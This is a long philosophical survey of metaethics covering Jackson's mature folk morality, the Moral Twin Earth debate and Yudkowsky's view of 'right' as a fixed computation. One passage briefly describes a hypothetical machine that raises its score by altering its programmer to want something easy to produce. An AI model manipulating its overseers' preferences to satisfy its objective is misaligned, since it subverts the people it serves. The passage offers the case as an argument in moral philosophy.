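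Jackson developed the theory in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). Folk morality includes opinions about which ordinary facts matter morally, such as that killing someone is usually wrong. It also includes opinions that connect moral ideas with each other, such as that people have a duty to respect rights, and opinions that connect moral judgement with conduct, such as that a person who thinks an act right normally has some motive to do it. Jackson defined all the moral words together. We write down all of folk morality, replace each moral word with a blank, and ask which properties would make the result true if they filled the blanks. Rightness is the property that fits the blanks left by "right". The definition isn't circular because it contains no moral words.

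If Jackson had used the opinions people hold now, whatever is central to present opinion would be true by definition. He avoided this by distinguishing current folk morality from mature folk morality, the theory that current folk morality would become if people subjected it to full debate and critical reflection. The definition uses the mature theory:

x is right if and only if x has the property that plays the "right" role in mature folk morality.

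Suppose that most people in a slaveholding town in 1800 think it wrong to take a child from its mother without a very good reason, but also think that an owner may sell an enslaved woman's child. If full debate would lead them to give up the second opinion, because they could find no reason for the exception, then selling the child is already wrong in 1800 by the meaning of their own word "wrong". The townspeople are mistaken even though they have not had the debate. Present verdicts can be false in the same way. A later theory is not necessarily mature, because people in 2500 may have reached their opinions through propaganda or forgetting.

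This also answers part of Koons's objection about prior moral commitments, because Jackson's debaters start with the commitments of current folk morality and revise them through debate. But Jackson also had to assume that the debaters would end in agreement. He thought that people who argue about morality are already committed to this assumption, and he conceded that it might be false. If it were false, there would be several mature folk moralities, and the groups that held them would mean different things by "right".

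Horgan and Timmons used this gap to revive Moral Twin Earth by supposing that the twins' folk morality would mature into a different theory from ours. The twins' "right" would then mean something different from ours, and there would again be no disagreement. If we replace the twins with our descendants in 2500, the result depends on where our descendants' debate would lead. If their folk morality would mature into the same theory as ours, each generation can correct the other. If not, someone who wants a fixed standard can insist that "right", as we use it, refers to what our own folk morality would mature into.

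In *Moral Kombat* (2024), Elliott and Isserow doubted that disagreement between communities creates a special problem for theories like Jackson's. They described two people arguing about gender inequality, then supposed that one of them had spent his life in a place where people think differently about it. This makes it more likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that the two are talking past each other. Members of a single community also have different moral opinions, so a theory of meaning already has to explain how they can disagree, and the same explanation may work between communities. It helps less with communities whose opinions would still differ after any amount of argument, which is the case Horgan and Timmons had in mind.

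### Whether the twins and the Earthlings really disagree

One way to answer Horgan and Timmons is to find a theory on which both communities refer to the same thing. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord offered one in *Good on Twin Earth*. He observed that we defer to chemists about what water is but not to scientists about what is good, and that we change our view of what is good when our moral theory changes. He therefore proposed that the kinds that regulate moral words are normatively significant kinds, the ones moral theory would pick out as important, rather than the kinds that matter for causal explanation. If one such kind regulates both uses of "right", the twins and the Earthlings are talking about the same thing, and at least one side is mistaken about it.

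Mark van Roojen's "Knowing Enough to Disagree" (2005) takes a similar approach. Even in chemistry, causal contact alone does not determine what a word refers to. A glass of water is also a glass of liquid and a glass of something wet, so the type of inquiry people are engaged in must help determine which of these kinds their word refers to. Van Roojen argued that a naturalist can say the same about ethics. The twins and the Earthlings are engaged in the same inquiry, so their words can refer to the same property even though different properties have influenced how they use them.

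Such a theory would make disputes with later generations real, but it would offer little reassurance to someone who fixes "right" by human values. The shared standard would be whatever is normatively significant, and every generation's values, including ours, might fail to track it. The theorist also has to explain what makes a kind normatively significant. If a kind is significant because human beings care about it, then the twins, who care about something else, have their own normatively significant kind.

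In *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, another American philosopher, David Copp (2000), defended naturalism against the Moral Twin Earth argument, while admitting that naturalists have trouble explaining the authority of moral claims. He argued that our willingness to translate the twins' word as "right" does not prove that the two words refer to the same property, because translators often accept some difference. An English newspaper may call a foreign official a mayor because he does roughly what a mayor does, although the law gives him different powers.

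This helps a defender of the fixed standard, who can translate our descendants' word as "right" because it plays the same role in their lives, while denying that it refers to our standard. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, replied that Copp's efforts only made the difficulty clearer. They had a point, because the doctors seem to contradict each other as well as translate each other's words, and a loose translation does not make two compatible claims incompatible.

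David Merli offered three arguments in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002). He thought the story leaves out too much and becomes less convincing once someone fills in the details. For instance, it matters whether the twins would change their minds after years of argument with us. If they would, the same property may regulate both uses in the long run, and Boyd can agree that the doctors disagree. If no argument or experience could ever bring us and the twins to agree, it is less obvious that we are discussing the same question. So Merli also argued that, if we take the stipulations seriously, we should revise our first reaction.

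In his third argument, Merli allows that the moral words differ in reference but places the conflict in the last question a person has to answer before acting, which is what to do. He proposed that the "ought" in that question expresses an attitude or a decision and does not describe a property. The doctors' claims about what is "right" can then both be true even though the doctors disagree about whether to tell the lie. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed in 2013 that people in such cases may be disagreeing about how to use a word, as people did over whether to call Pluto a "planet".

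Merli's third proposal is a better fit than Copp's for someone who uses human values to fix what "right" refers to, because it keeps that reference fixed and explains why our disagreement with people in 2500 would not be merely verbal. But if the final question is what to do, we can still ask whether to do what is right, and the fixed standard does not answer that.

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014, published in 2016), Janice Dowell questioned whether our reactions to the story are evidence about meaning at all. She first noted that describing the twins as using the word "right" begs the question, because linguists usually distinguish words by their meanings, so she called the twins' word "R" instead. In Putnam's case, we judge whether our own word "water" applies to a strange liquid. In Horgan and Timmons's case, we have to judge whether "R", a word in a language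 that nobody speaks, means the same as "right". A person can speak perfectly good English without being able to do this, just as someone can use "elm" competently without knowing what would make a word in an imaginary language mean "elm".

She supported this with facts about how children learn words. The average child has learned about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, often after hearing a word only once, and blind children learn as fast as sighted ones. Children learn moral words early, and it is implausible that they also learn to compare languages at the same time. Dowell thought the evidence better fits the view that each child picks up some fallible way of recognising what a word applies to, good enough for the child's surroundings.

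Dowell borrowed the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of reference, in which a word's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. Millikan gives the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail to warn others. Although most splashes are false alarms, the splash means danger because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. Similarly, whether "R" and "right" share a reference depends on the history of their use, which an ordinary speaker may not know.

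Dowell's argument is a strong defence against Horgan and Timmons, but it also weakens a common argument for a fixed standard. Dowell noted that on Millikan's theory our reactions to Putnam's own case are not evidence either. The common argument relies on a reaction of the same type, that cruelty would not be right even if everyone approved of it. A defender of the fixed standard who accepts Dowell's argument can keep this as a moral conviction, but can no longer offer it as evidence about the meaning of "right". Dowell's argument also concerns imaginary languages, whereas historians regularly translate the moral words of real slaveholding societies and take themselves to disagree with the people who used them. This kind of evidence is available for past centuries but not for future ones.

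Naturalists can also accept that the doctors do not disagree, a response Rubin examined in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014). This response fits the fixed standard well, and Yudkowsky took a similar view of his invented aliens, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. It also does not make morality a matter of opinion. The philosopher Sharon Street had argued that if other communities' evaluative words could have designated other properties, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better. The philosopher Timothy Williamson replied that both communities might still be expressing truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. Justin Clarke-Doane agreed in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), because the only thing that depends on us is which property our word picks out.

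But Street's question about whose sense is better remains. Even if the two doctors accept this account and agree on every fact about what is right in each sense, they still have to decide whether to lie to the dying man. The philosopher Matti Eklund later wrote a book about alternative concepts of this kind. Parents face the same choice over a longer period when they decide which standard to teach their children to care about.

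## Yudkowsky's account of "right" as a fixed computation (2008–2012)

Yudkowsky argued that parents choosing a standard to teach their children have no neutral position from which to compare the candidates. They don't need one, he thought, because anyone who asks which standard would be better to teach is already judging by some standard. He developed this account in 2008 in a long series of blog posts that culminated in *The Meaning of Right*. His aim was partly practical, since he wanted to build a machine that would do what is right and so needed to know what "right" meant.

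When he was younger, Yudkowsky suspected that human moral beliefs might all be as mistaken as the old defence of slavery, and he tried to be ready to obey an external morality if he ever discovered one. He later thought he should have asked himself how he knew that morality wasn't just doing whatever Emperor Ming, the tyrant in the Flash Gordon comics, says. Anyone sure that it isn't must already know something about morality. Someone who believes in an external morality can accept this and add that our convictions are evidence of that morality, just as seeing trees is evidence that they exist. Yudkowsky replied that if a great light in the sky told us that pain is better than happiness and that we should kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey, and he saw no moral reason to do so.

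### A property that a mind computes

Suppose a child is tied to a railway track and a switch will stop the train. If we ought to flip the switch, we also ought to pull a string that flips it, or press a button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky thought it would make no sense to say that we should save the child but not press the button. If someone asks why we should press it, and keeps asking why, we name a later event each time until we reach the child's survival. We might add that the child could become a great scientist, but the same person can ask why that matters. Eventually we have no further reason to give, and the last thing we named is a terminal value.

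Yudkowsky next described a simple machine that saves children. It starts from the outcomes in which the child lives and works backwards, labelling every event that would lead to one of them. When it finds a labelled sequence of actions it can perform, it performs it. Whether "jump in the air" gets the label depends both on whether jumping would in fact save the child and on the machine's procedure, which determines what the label stands for. He proposed that our sense of "should" is how such a procedure feels from the inside, although the human procedure is far more complicated.

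Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain why this account does not make rightness an illusion. In his example, people's brains automatically register the remainder when the number of things in a group is divided by five. Seventeen pebbles leave a remainder of 2, so in this respect they look the same to these people as two pebbles or twelve. The people might not know how to count, and would just have five words for five different looks. They would be wrong to think of the look as a separate ingredient of the pebbles, like an electric charge. But it would still be true that a group of 17 had the same look as a group of 2, and false that it looked like a group of 3. A property is real in this sense if there is a definite way to work it out.

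Unlike colours as Blackburn understood them, remainders do not change when the people who register them do. If their brains changed so that 17 pebbles looked like 3, dividing 17 by 5 would still leave 2, and their brains would have stopped registering remainders. We can state the rule for remainders without mentioning anyone's brain, but nobody can state the rule for rightness, and our own moral reactions are the main evidence of what it is.

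To explain what he meant by a fixed rule, Yudkowsky used a distinction between functions that take two inputs and functions that take one. "Sexy" can work as a two-place word, which needs both an admirer and someone to admire. It can also work as a one-place word that stands for one particular taste. He named one such taste "Sexiness_20934", and whether somebody has Sexiness_20934 does not depend on who is looking. We can read "right" in the same two ways:

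- Two-place reading: Right(judge, act) finds out how the judge chooses between actions, and applies that standard to the act.
- One-place reading: Right(act) applies one particular standard to the act, whoever is judging.

Yudkowsky treated "right" as a one-place function. Many other such functions exist, just as there are many tastes, but on his account "right" refers to only one of them.

### What the computation asks

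For the machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living". For a human, Yudkowsky wrote, it stands for a huge computation that covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has prevailed, and much else. In a later discussion he recommended a list by the American philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Boyd's list of human goods is similar, but Boyd thought the goods belong together because they support each other, while Yudkowsky thought natural selection had left us with many separate values and no single criterion behind them. In his view, any of these values could be outweighed by others. For example, he judged that it would not be right to drag the child off the track if this made everyone on Earth unable to love.

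Nobody can write the computation down, because it is too long and people use it without being able to inspect it. Yudkowsky included in it both what a person values today and the moral arguments that would change her mind if she heard them. Her present values therefore only approximate the ones she would have after hearing all the arguments, and her present verdicts may be wrong. Jackson's mature folk morality allows for error in much the same way, though Jackson began with a community's debate and Yudkowsky with one person's responses to argument. Yudkowsky added that the idealised values might not be fully coherent.

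A man who finds interracial marriage disgusting might offer his disgust as a moral intuition. Yudkowsky replied that there is no general rule that we must obey our intuitions. In ordinary argument we use them without mentioning them, as when we point out that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody. The man can reject his own reaction because of other things he cares about.

Koons's problem of how to tell a corrupt response from a sound one arises here too, and Yudkowsky accepted that his answer is circular. On his account, what counts as an argument is part of the computation, so we examine each part of our morality with the help of the rest, just as we can only examine our reasoning by reasoning. This describes fairly well how people revise their moral opinions, but it does not guarantee that they will revise them well. If no argument could move a slaveholder to give up his contempt,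 then by his own computation he has nothing to correct.

### The pill

Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. On the two-place reading, it is now right for you to kill, because the function's output depends on your current standard. On the one-place reading it is still wrong, because the output depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy and so on, and not on what you want. Yudkowsky wrote that you might go ahead and kill, but something other than morality would then be controlling your actions.

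The rigidified definition of value gives the same verdict, but only by referring to people's actual responses. Yudkowsky's function does not refer to responses, which brings it closer to what Vallentyne called objectivism.

### Ord's summary and the two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing the post as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and explained why in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008). The two accounts seem to differ on the pill. A person who has taken it might still try to kill after learning every relevant fact, and Ord's summary would then imply that he should kill.

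Yudkowsky's own explanation began with a machine instructed to "do what I want". In his example, the machine gives a score of 20 to a world with 20 units of something its programmer wants weakly, and 60 to a world with 30 units of something the programmer wants strongly. If the first thing is hard to obtain, the machine does best by changing the programmer until he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then producing iron atoms. People do not judge the future this way. If we did, we would be glad to let someone alter us to want something easy to get.

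A reader objected that ascetics train themselves to want less. Another replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means to something else, and keep their terminal values. For instance, an ascetic who gives up rich food for peace of mind already values peace of mind.

Yudkowsky then compared two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first computes 2 + 3, so it is wrong if it displays 7. The second computes what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky held that we are like the first calculator, except that we cannot read the question we are trying to answer. When we wonder what we should do, we are not trying to predict our own decision. If we were, whatever we decided would be right.

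One argument against defining right simply as whatever people will come to approve of is that people who accepted this definition and wanted to know what was right could only think about what they were going to think. Yudkowsky allowed that arguments can change our terminal values, and even what we count as a moral argument. The question stays fixed only in the sense that all these changes develop from one starting point.

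Ord then asked where the fixed question comes from. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's pleasure equally if she heard certain arguments. No other argument would ever change her mind. Ord asked whether her question is "what maximises Mary's pleasure?" or "what maximises the sum of pleasure?" On his summary, it is the second. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's present question includes both her concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that "should" refers to what the question becomes once we extrapolate it, which he thought might well be "what maximises the sum of pleasure?".

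The two of them gave nearly the same answer about Mary, but they would differ over changes caused by something other than facts and arguments. Yudkowsky held that learning a fact helps us see what we should do and that being drugged does not, and he said that these were his own moral judgements. He also admitted that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order, so a theorist has to choose how to extrapolate a person's values, and a critic could challenge that choice on moral grounds. The theorist cannot reply that the correct way is whichever one the extrapolated values would endorse, because the theory would then have the second calculator's fault, and any outcome could be correct by its own standards. Yudkowsky concluded that we have to start from the question as it now stands.

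Yudkowsky was justified in rejecting Ord's summary as an account of what "should" means, since a person who wonders whether to save a child is thinking about the child, not her own hypothetical behaviour. But when Ord asked what makes a particular question, rather than some other, Mary's, Yudkowsky's answer relied on Mary's responses to facts and arguments, which is close to what Ord had proposed.

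### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky illustrated his view with an invented species in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, published the same month. The Pebblesorters care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They agree that 23 and 29 are correct, but cannot explain why. A leader, Biko, once declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his followers built many more. Over the following centuries, educated opinion turned against 91, and the Pebblesorters scattered all the heaps of that size. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

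The reader can work out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which the Pebblesorters have not noticed. Ninety-one is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103, so Biko was wrong by the standard he was trying to apply, although nobody of his time could have stated it. Some cynical Pebblesorter philosophers, the Heap Relativists, say that nothing makes 91 really incorrect and that opinions about heaps have merely changed at random. They are wrong about their own species, because 91 was incorrect by the Pebblesorters' standard all along, and later generations discovered this.

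Yudkowsky also uses the story to warn against expecting intelligence alone to lead to a particular morality. Most Pebblesorters assume that a clever enough machine would see at a glance that a heap of 8 is incorrect. Human readers know that 8 is not prime but feel no urge to scatter the heap.

In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky asked how we and the Pebblesorters should describe each other. He used the prefix "p-" for their standard. It is p-right to divide a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and music is p-pointless because it does not help anyone to sort pebbles. We can agree with this, and they can agree that dividing the heap does nothing to make life happier or more just, and so has nothing to do with what we call right. The two species would then agree on the facts but do different things. Asked which standard he chose, Yudkowsky answered that he chose the human one because it was right,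 not because it was human, whereas the Pebblesorters choose theirs because it is p-right.

This is the same as responding to Moral Twin Earth by denying that the two doctors really disagree. But Yudkowsky chose an easier case than Horgan and Timmons did, because we naturally translate the twins' word as "right", while hardly anybody would translate the Pebblesorters' word for a correct heap that way.

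In later discussions, a critic pointed out that a defender of slavery could have used the same method to say that abolitionists were talking only about "abolitionism", not morality. The theory therefore has to say when two people are applying the same standard differently and when they are applying different standards. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that they share a standard if they share the underlying computation. Nobody can inspect the computation, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is whether arguments that persuade one side also persuade the other. By this test, the two countries in the parable shared a standard, because the heaps of 103 and 19 persuaded them both. The replies about moral progress depend heavily on whether we share a standard with the slaveholders.

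### Why Moore's question seems open

Yudkowsky answered Moore's open question argument by first distinguishing two kinds of question. If we ask whether it was right to flip a switch, we may learn something by finding out whether a child survived or, if we already know all the facts, by working out what our moral standard implies. If we ask why happiness is good and replace "good" with what it stands for, we are asking why happiness matches a list that contains happiness, survival, justice, individuality and so on. He compared this to asking why 4 = 4, and the first kind of question to asking why 2 + 2 = 4.

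Yudkowsky applied the same idea to his own theory. A reader may grant that an act satisfies the huge computation and still ask whether it is right. He replied that "the huge computation" and "right" refer to the same thing. If we could write both out in full, the statement that they are identical would read A = A. We cannot, so the question still seems open. In his view, any short definition of goodness will also omit something we care about. People notice the gap and wrongly conclude that goodness must be a further property that no list could capture.

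This explains more than the comparison with water, because it gives a reason why the question would seem open even if the theory is true. But it does not fit well with Yudkowsky's own account of the computation, which includes arguments we have not yet heard. One of them might persuade us to drop something from the list or to value it less. So "is happiness good?" is less like "is 4 equal to 4?" than he suggested, and a person who asks it may reasonably be wondering whether there is a good argument against happiness.

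The Pebblesorters can give the same answer. If one of their philosophers asks why prime heaps are p-right, he too will eventually reach a sentence of the form A = A. Yudkowsky's answer therefore defends the claim that rightness could be a natural property, but it cannot show that this property deserves our loyalty more than another.

### The charge of relativism

In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Allan Crossman argued that the theory was close to moral relativism. Using an encyclopedia entry, he defined relativism as the view that no universal standard exists for judging whether an ethical claim is true. He granted that whether an act is good according to a particular person's computation is an objective matter. But he thought that nothing except the computations themselves could show one to be more correct than another. Ord agreed and said the more technical name for such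 a view was moral anti-realism.

Yudkowsky repeatedly denied that he was a relativist. A relativist, as he understood the word, would have to say that if we wanted to eat babies, it would be right to eat them, whereas his theory implies that it would still be wrong. When critics asked why we should do what we prefer and not what some alien species prefers, he answered that children should live and be happy, and refused to cite our preferences as the reason. He agreed that a fact about human brains explains why he finds this answer compelling, but he did not treat that fact as part of the justification.

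These replies answer the crude version of relativism, on which an act becomes right when someone approves of it. Yudkowsky openly accepted another claim that many people mean by relativism. He did not believe that any moral argument would persuade every possible mind, such as a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. Crossman makes a different point, that for everything Yudkowsky says in favour of the human standard, the Pebblesorters can say something parallel in favour of theirs.

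Yudkowsky replied that the two sides are not symmetrical, because when we ask whether our standard is better or less arbitrary than theirs, "better" and "arbitrary" are our words and already refer to our standard. By that standard, caring about people is better than caring about heaps. This reply is consistent, and it answers Street's question about whose sense of "good" is better by denying that the question has a neutral meaning. Someone who thinks it has one will not be satisfied, and Yudkowsky can only reply that they have not explained what it is.

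### Chappell's reading

The philosopher Richard Chappell offered a clearer statement of the theory in a discussion in 2011. He thought that Yudkowsky's critics were confusing what "right" means with the reason it has that meaning. On his reading, the theory makes two claims:

- "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things in the world, such as people's survival and happiness.
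- "Right" has this meaning because the speaker, after some suitable idealisation, desires X, Y and Z.

The desires appear only in the second claim. They fix the reference of "right", as the stick fixes the reference of "metre" in Kripke's example. If Chappell had had a killer's desires, murder would still have been wrong, because we use "wrong" in our own sense when we describe that situation. But the killer Chappell would have spoken a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" was true, so he and the real Chappell would have been talking past each other.

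Chappell did not accept the theory he described. He thought people whose basic values differ can still disagree about which values are correct, and the theory rules this out. It also makes people implausibly infallible. A person who understands how "right" gets its meaning could know without further thought that her own deepest values are right, just as Kripke's speaker knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long.

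One reply is that a person can easily be mistaken about her deepest values, since nobody can read the computation. Chappell granted that this allows for more mistakes, but thought that the extra mistakes were all of the same kind as errors about how to achieve an agreed aim. He argued that a being who knew all the facts and their logical consequences could still wonder whether its idealised values were correct, but that on Yudkowsky's theory it could not be wrong about this. He suggested that people who share Yudkowsky's scientific outlook would do better to be error theorists, who hold that moral claims aim to describe objective values and are untrue because there are none.

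This objection is only as strong as our belief that such a being could be mistaken. Yudkowsky can ask what it would be mistaken about, as he did with the light in the sky. The objection is stronger when we imagine a slaveholder whose contempt survives every argument, because we want to say that he is mistaken about his values. Yudkowsky can say so too, in his own sense of "right", but he has to add that the slaveholder may not be mistaken in the slaveholder's sense.

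### Is "right" a rigid designator?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2012 essay "By Which It May Be Judged". In it, three people find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks a fair division would take equal account of everyone's ideas about fairness. Yudkowsky agreed with Yancy. His argument against Xannon's view involves the same problem as the second calculator. If "fair" meant only "what everyone thinks is fair", he argued, the definition would be empty, because it would not tell people what they were supposed to be thinking about.

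He went on to argue that moral truths are logical rather than physical, because no change to the physical world could make it good to slaughter babies. Even if a stone tablet of moral laws existed, rewriting it would not make slaughtering babies any better. He took a truth to be logical if we cannot coherently picture a world in which it is false.

On Kripke's account, "water is H2O" is true in every possible world without being a truth of logic. So the fact that no imaginable change would make cruelty right does not show that its wrongness is a truth of logic, because that would also be so if "right" is a rigid designator.

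The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie but not about logic. He pointed out that logical reasoning needs axioms, and argued that Yudkowsky had assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Pigliucci thought the axioms of morality come from the biology of conscious social animals. A reader suggested that they disagreed less than it seemed, since Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why humans care about one logical standard rather than another. Pigliucci doubted that this was compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgement is logic "all the way down".

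The reader's suggestion is sound about justification, because on Yudkowsky's theory no fact about biology is among the reasons for sparing a child. But Pigliucci was right that logic gives no basis for choosing between standards. A rule that ranks worlds by the number of paperclips in them is as well defined as one that ranks them by human happiness, and only facts about us explain why "right" refers to one standard rather than another. In *The pie example appears to treat “fair” as a 1-place word*, a critic complained that Yudkowsky was trying to move his stone tablet from his own head into the world of logic, where it would have to share the space with every other possible tablet.

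Several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that his view sounded like a theory of rigid designation, but he resisted the label in the 2012 essay. He wrote that someone who hears the word "numbers" and thinks of geometry isn't making a false claim, but has attached the sound to something else. He cared about fairness itself, not the word "fair", and thought that talk of designation added an unnecessary step.

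But rigid designation does not imply that everyone who makes the same sound must mean the same thing. Kripke had already corrected that misunderstanding, and readers pointed out the mistake. Pigliucci complained in a footnote that Yudkowsky had missed the distinction between philosophy of language and logic. Chappell then explained that the label was meant only to show how desires could fix the reference of moral words without being part of what those words are about. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded good to him, but he still wanted to put it without the word "reference", since he did not regard reference as one of the basic facts of the world.

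The texts support Chappell's reading, and Yudkowsky's complaint was mostly about vocabulary. In *The Meaning of Right* he wrote that when he says "right" he refers to a particular one-place function, and that this function gives the same verdict about a world in which he has taken the pill. That is rigid designation in Kripke's sense. Yudkowsky wanted to talk about fairness and not about the word "fair", but he still needs Chappell's second claim, that something about him or about human beings must explain why he refers to this function and not to one of countless others.

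His exchange with Ord does complicate the first claim. Chappell's "promotes X, Y and Z" suggests a settled list of goods, but for Yudkowsky the meaning of "right" also depends on what the right arguments would add to the list or remove from it.

The texts are less clear about whose values fix the reference. Chappell took them to be the speaker's, and much of *The Meaning of Right* fits this, since Yudkowsky wrote there about the arguments that would sway him. But he also wrote that there is much cause to hope that the computations of "neurologically intact" human beings will overlap, and he expected few moral disputes between them to be beyond resolution. If the speaker's own values fix the reference, two people whose computations differ use "right" to refer to different things. If a standard common to human beings fixes it, a speaker could be wrong about what is right even after hearing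 every argument that would move her, and the slaveholder with the incurable contempt could be wrong in his own sense of "right" as well as in ours.

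## Why newer or fitter values are not thereby better (2008–2009)

Whether the speaker's own values or values common to all human beings fix the reference of "right", Yudkowsky's account has the same consequence for later generations. Their values are not better than ours just because they came later, or because they displaced ours. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. When we call one value system better than another, we rank them by the fixed standard.
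2. The fixed standard takes account of things like whether people survive, whether they are happy and whether they control their own lives. It does not take account of when a value system began or how well it competes, except where the standard itself cares about these.
3. So a value system is not better merely because it is newer or more successful.

The exceptions in premise 2 are real. Customs that lead a community to starve are bad by our standard because people die. Most of us enjoy variety, so a new kind of music may be worth having partly because it is new. But newness and survival matter in these cases because our standard gives them weight, and it could give them less.

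Newness and success can also be evidence that values are better. A long queue outside a restaurant is a reason to expect good food, though the queue doesn't make the food good. Later generations may know more than we do, and a custom may have lasted for centuries because it served people well, though it may also have lasted because it helped its followers conquer their neighbours.

The conclusion follows easily from the premises, so the dispute is about whether to accept them. Someone who thinks values are better just because they are later or fitter has to deny premise 1 and name another measure.

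### One pair of outcomes, two scores

Suppose, far too simply, that our standard scores an outcome as twice its joy plus its knowledge, while some later agents care only about how many copies of themselves exist. We and they compare two possible futures, A and B.

| Outcome | Joy | Knowledge | Copies | Our score (2 × joy + knowledge) | Their score (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
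| B | 1 | 8 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

We call A better, and the later agents call B better. On the view under discussion, our claim means that A has the higher total of 2 × joy + knowledge, which is true, since 25 is more than 10. Theirs means that B has more copies, which is also true. Each side can check and accept the other's claim, but they would still be in conflict because at most one of the two futures can happen.

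We can score a value system by the outcome its followers would choose. The later agents would choose B, so by our standard their system gets 10 and ours gets 25. The scores would be the same even if they outnumbered us and brought about B, because our formula doesn't count how many copies of a value system exist.

Now suppose we care a little about the number of copies and add *w* points for each one. Then A scores 25 + 3*w* and B scores 10 + 100*w*, so B is better if *w* is greater than 15/97, or about 0.155. The later agents would then be bringing about the better future, but only because our standard gave copies that much weight.

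Adding the two original scores together doesn't settle the dispute, because the winner depends on the unit we use to count copies. If we count them individually, A gets 28 and B gets 110, so B wins. If we count them in hundreds, A gets 25.03 and B gets 11, so A wins. Choosing the unit means deciding how much a copy matters compared with joy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

We could also be wrong by our own standard. If we had overestimated the joy in A and its true value was 2, A would score only 9 and we should prefer B.

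### Why "actually" is not enough

The example assumed without argument that our word "better" refers to our scoring rule. Adding "actually" to a definition of value does not guarantee this, because our descendants' responses will be actual too.

To exclude them, the definition has to mention a time. Let *a* be the actual world and *t*₀ the time at which we are speaking, and suppose we ask whether something is a value at some other time *t*:

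- World fixed: x is a value at *t* if and only if the people living in *a* at *t* would be disposed to value x.
- World and time fixed: x is a value at *t* if and only if the people living in *a* at *t*₀ would be disposed to value x.

If *t* is the year 2500, the world-fixed definition refers to our descendants, and the other refers to us. The word "now" fixes the time, as "actually" fixes the world. In "one day everyone now alive will be dead", "now" refers to the moment of speaking, not the future day. Without it, the sentence would absurdly mean that everyone alive on some future day will be dead on that day.

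Kripke defined the metre as the length of a stick at a particular time. With water, the need to specify a time is easy to overlook, because the lakes contain the same liquid from one century to the next. But if XYZ replaced the water in every lake by 2500, we would have to say that "water" refers to the liquid that was in the lakes when we fixed the reference. People's dispositions do change, so a theory that relies on them must specify a time.

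Another option is to consult everyone who ever lives about what is valuable. But future people may greatly outnumber us, so under majority rule the most numerous generations would decide. Success in competition would then count after all, because the values that spread furthest would have the most votes.

One argument for using present speakers in the definition is linguistic. When a person in Paris says "here", she means Paris, without claiming that Paris is more important than other places. If "right" works like this, it refers to the speaker's standard without implying that her generation has special authority. But then this fact about language gives nobody a reason to follow her own generation's standard, just as the meaning of "here" gives nobody a reason to stay in Paris.

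A better answer is that our choices affect what our descendants will value. Suppose a town has to decide whether its schools should teach children to prize obedience or independence, and either kind of schooling would succeed. If the town judges its choice by the values the children grow up to have, either choice will turn out to be correct, because the children will be glad of whichever value they learned. The town needs a standard that does not depend on its decision, because this one has the same flaw as Yudkowsky's second calculator, which is right whatever it displays.

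However, the town's decision can't change what its great-grandparents valued either, so their standard would be just as stable, and this argument gives no reason to prefer the present one. The townspeople can only explain why they don't use the older standard by saying that they think it mistaken or don't share it, and so they are already judging by their own. Every generation is in the same position. Each speaker therefore has a fixed standard and applies it to all times, but this doesn't show that speakers in different centuries have the same one.

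### No general licence

In "No License To Be Human" (20 August 2008), Yudkowsky rejected a simple defence of the present standard, that it is ours or that it is human. He also refused to cite human preferences as the reason for saving a child.

Yudkowsky also denied that a mind is correct because it approves of itself on reflection. If five people explore a city and draw accurate maps, the maps will agree. But someone who stays at home can invent a map and make four copies, and those five will also agree. He also imagined creatures who reason that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When we object that this reasoning has always failed, they reply that it is therefore likely to work next time. Their reasoning is consistent but leads to terrible predictions.

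Yudkowsky compared this with a result in mathematical logic. Suppose we extend Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, by adding the axiom "if this system proves P, then P is true" for every statement P, where "this system" includes the new axioms. Löb's theorem states that if such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P", it can prove P. Our system has this axiom for every P, including "1 = 2", so it proves that 1 = 2 and is worthless. Yudkowsky thought that a person should similarly use her moral standard without adding a rule that whatever it approves of is right.

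The comparison is suggestive but does not settle the moral question. We can check the strange reasoners against coins and the invented maps against streets and find them wrong, but we have no comparable way to show that a consistent morality is wrong. Yudkowsky's theory also implies something close to the rule he rejects, because in it "right" refers to whatever the speaker's computation would approve of after hearing all the arguments. He can reply that this is true of our word "right" and does not give every mind permission to trust itself, but Chappell's objection that the theory makes us too close to infallible still applies.

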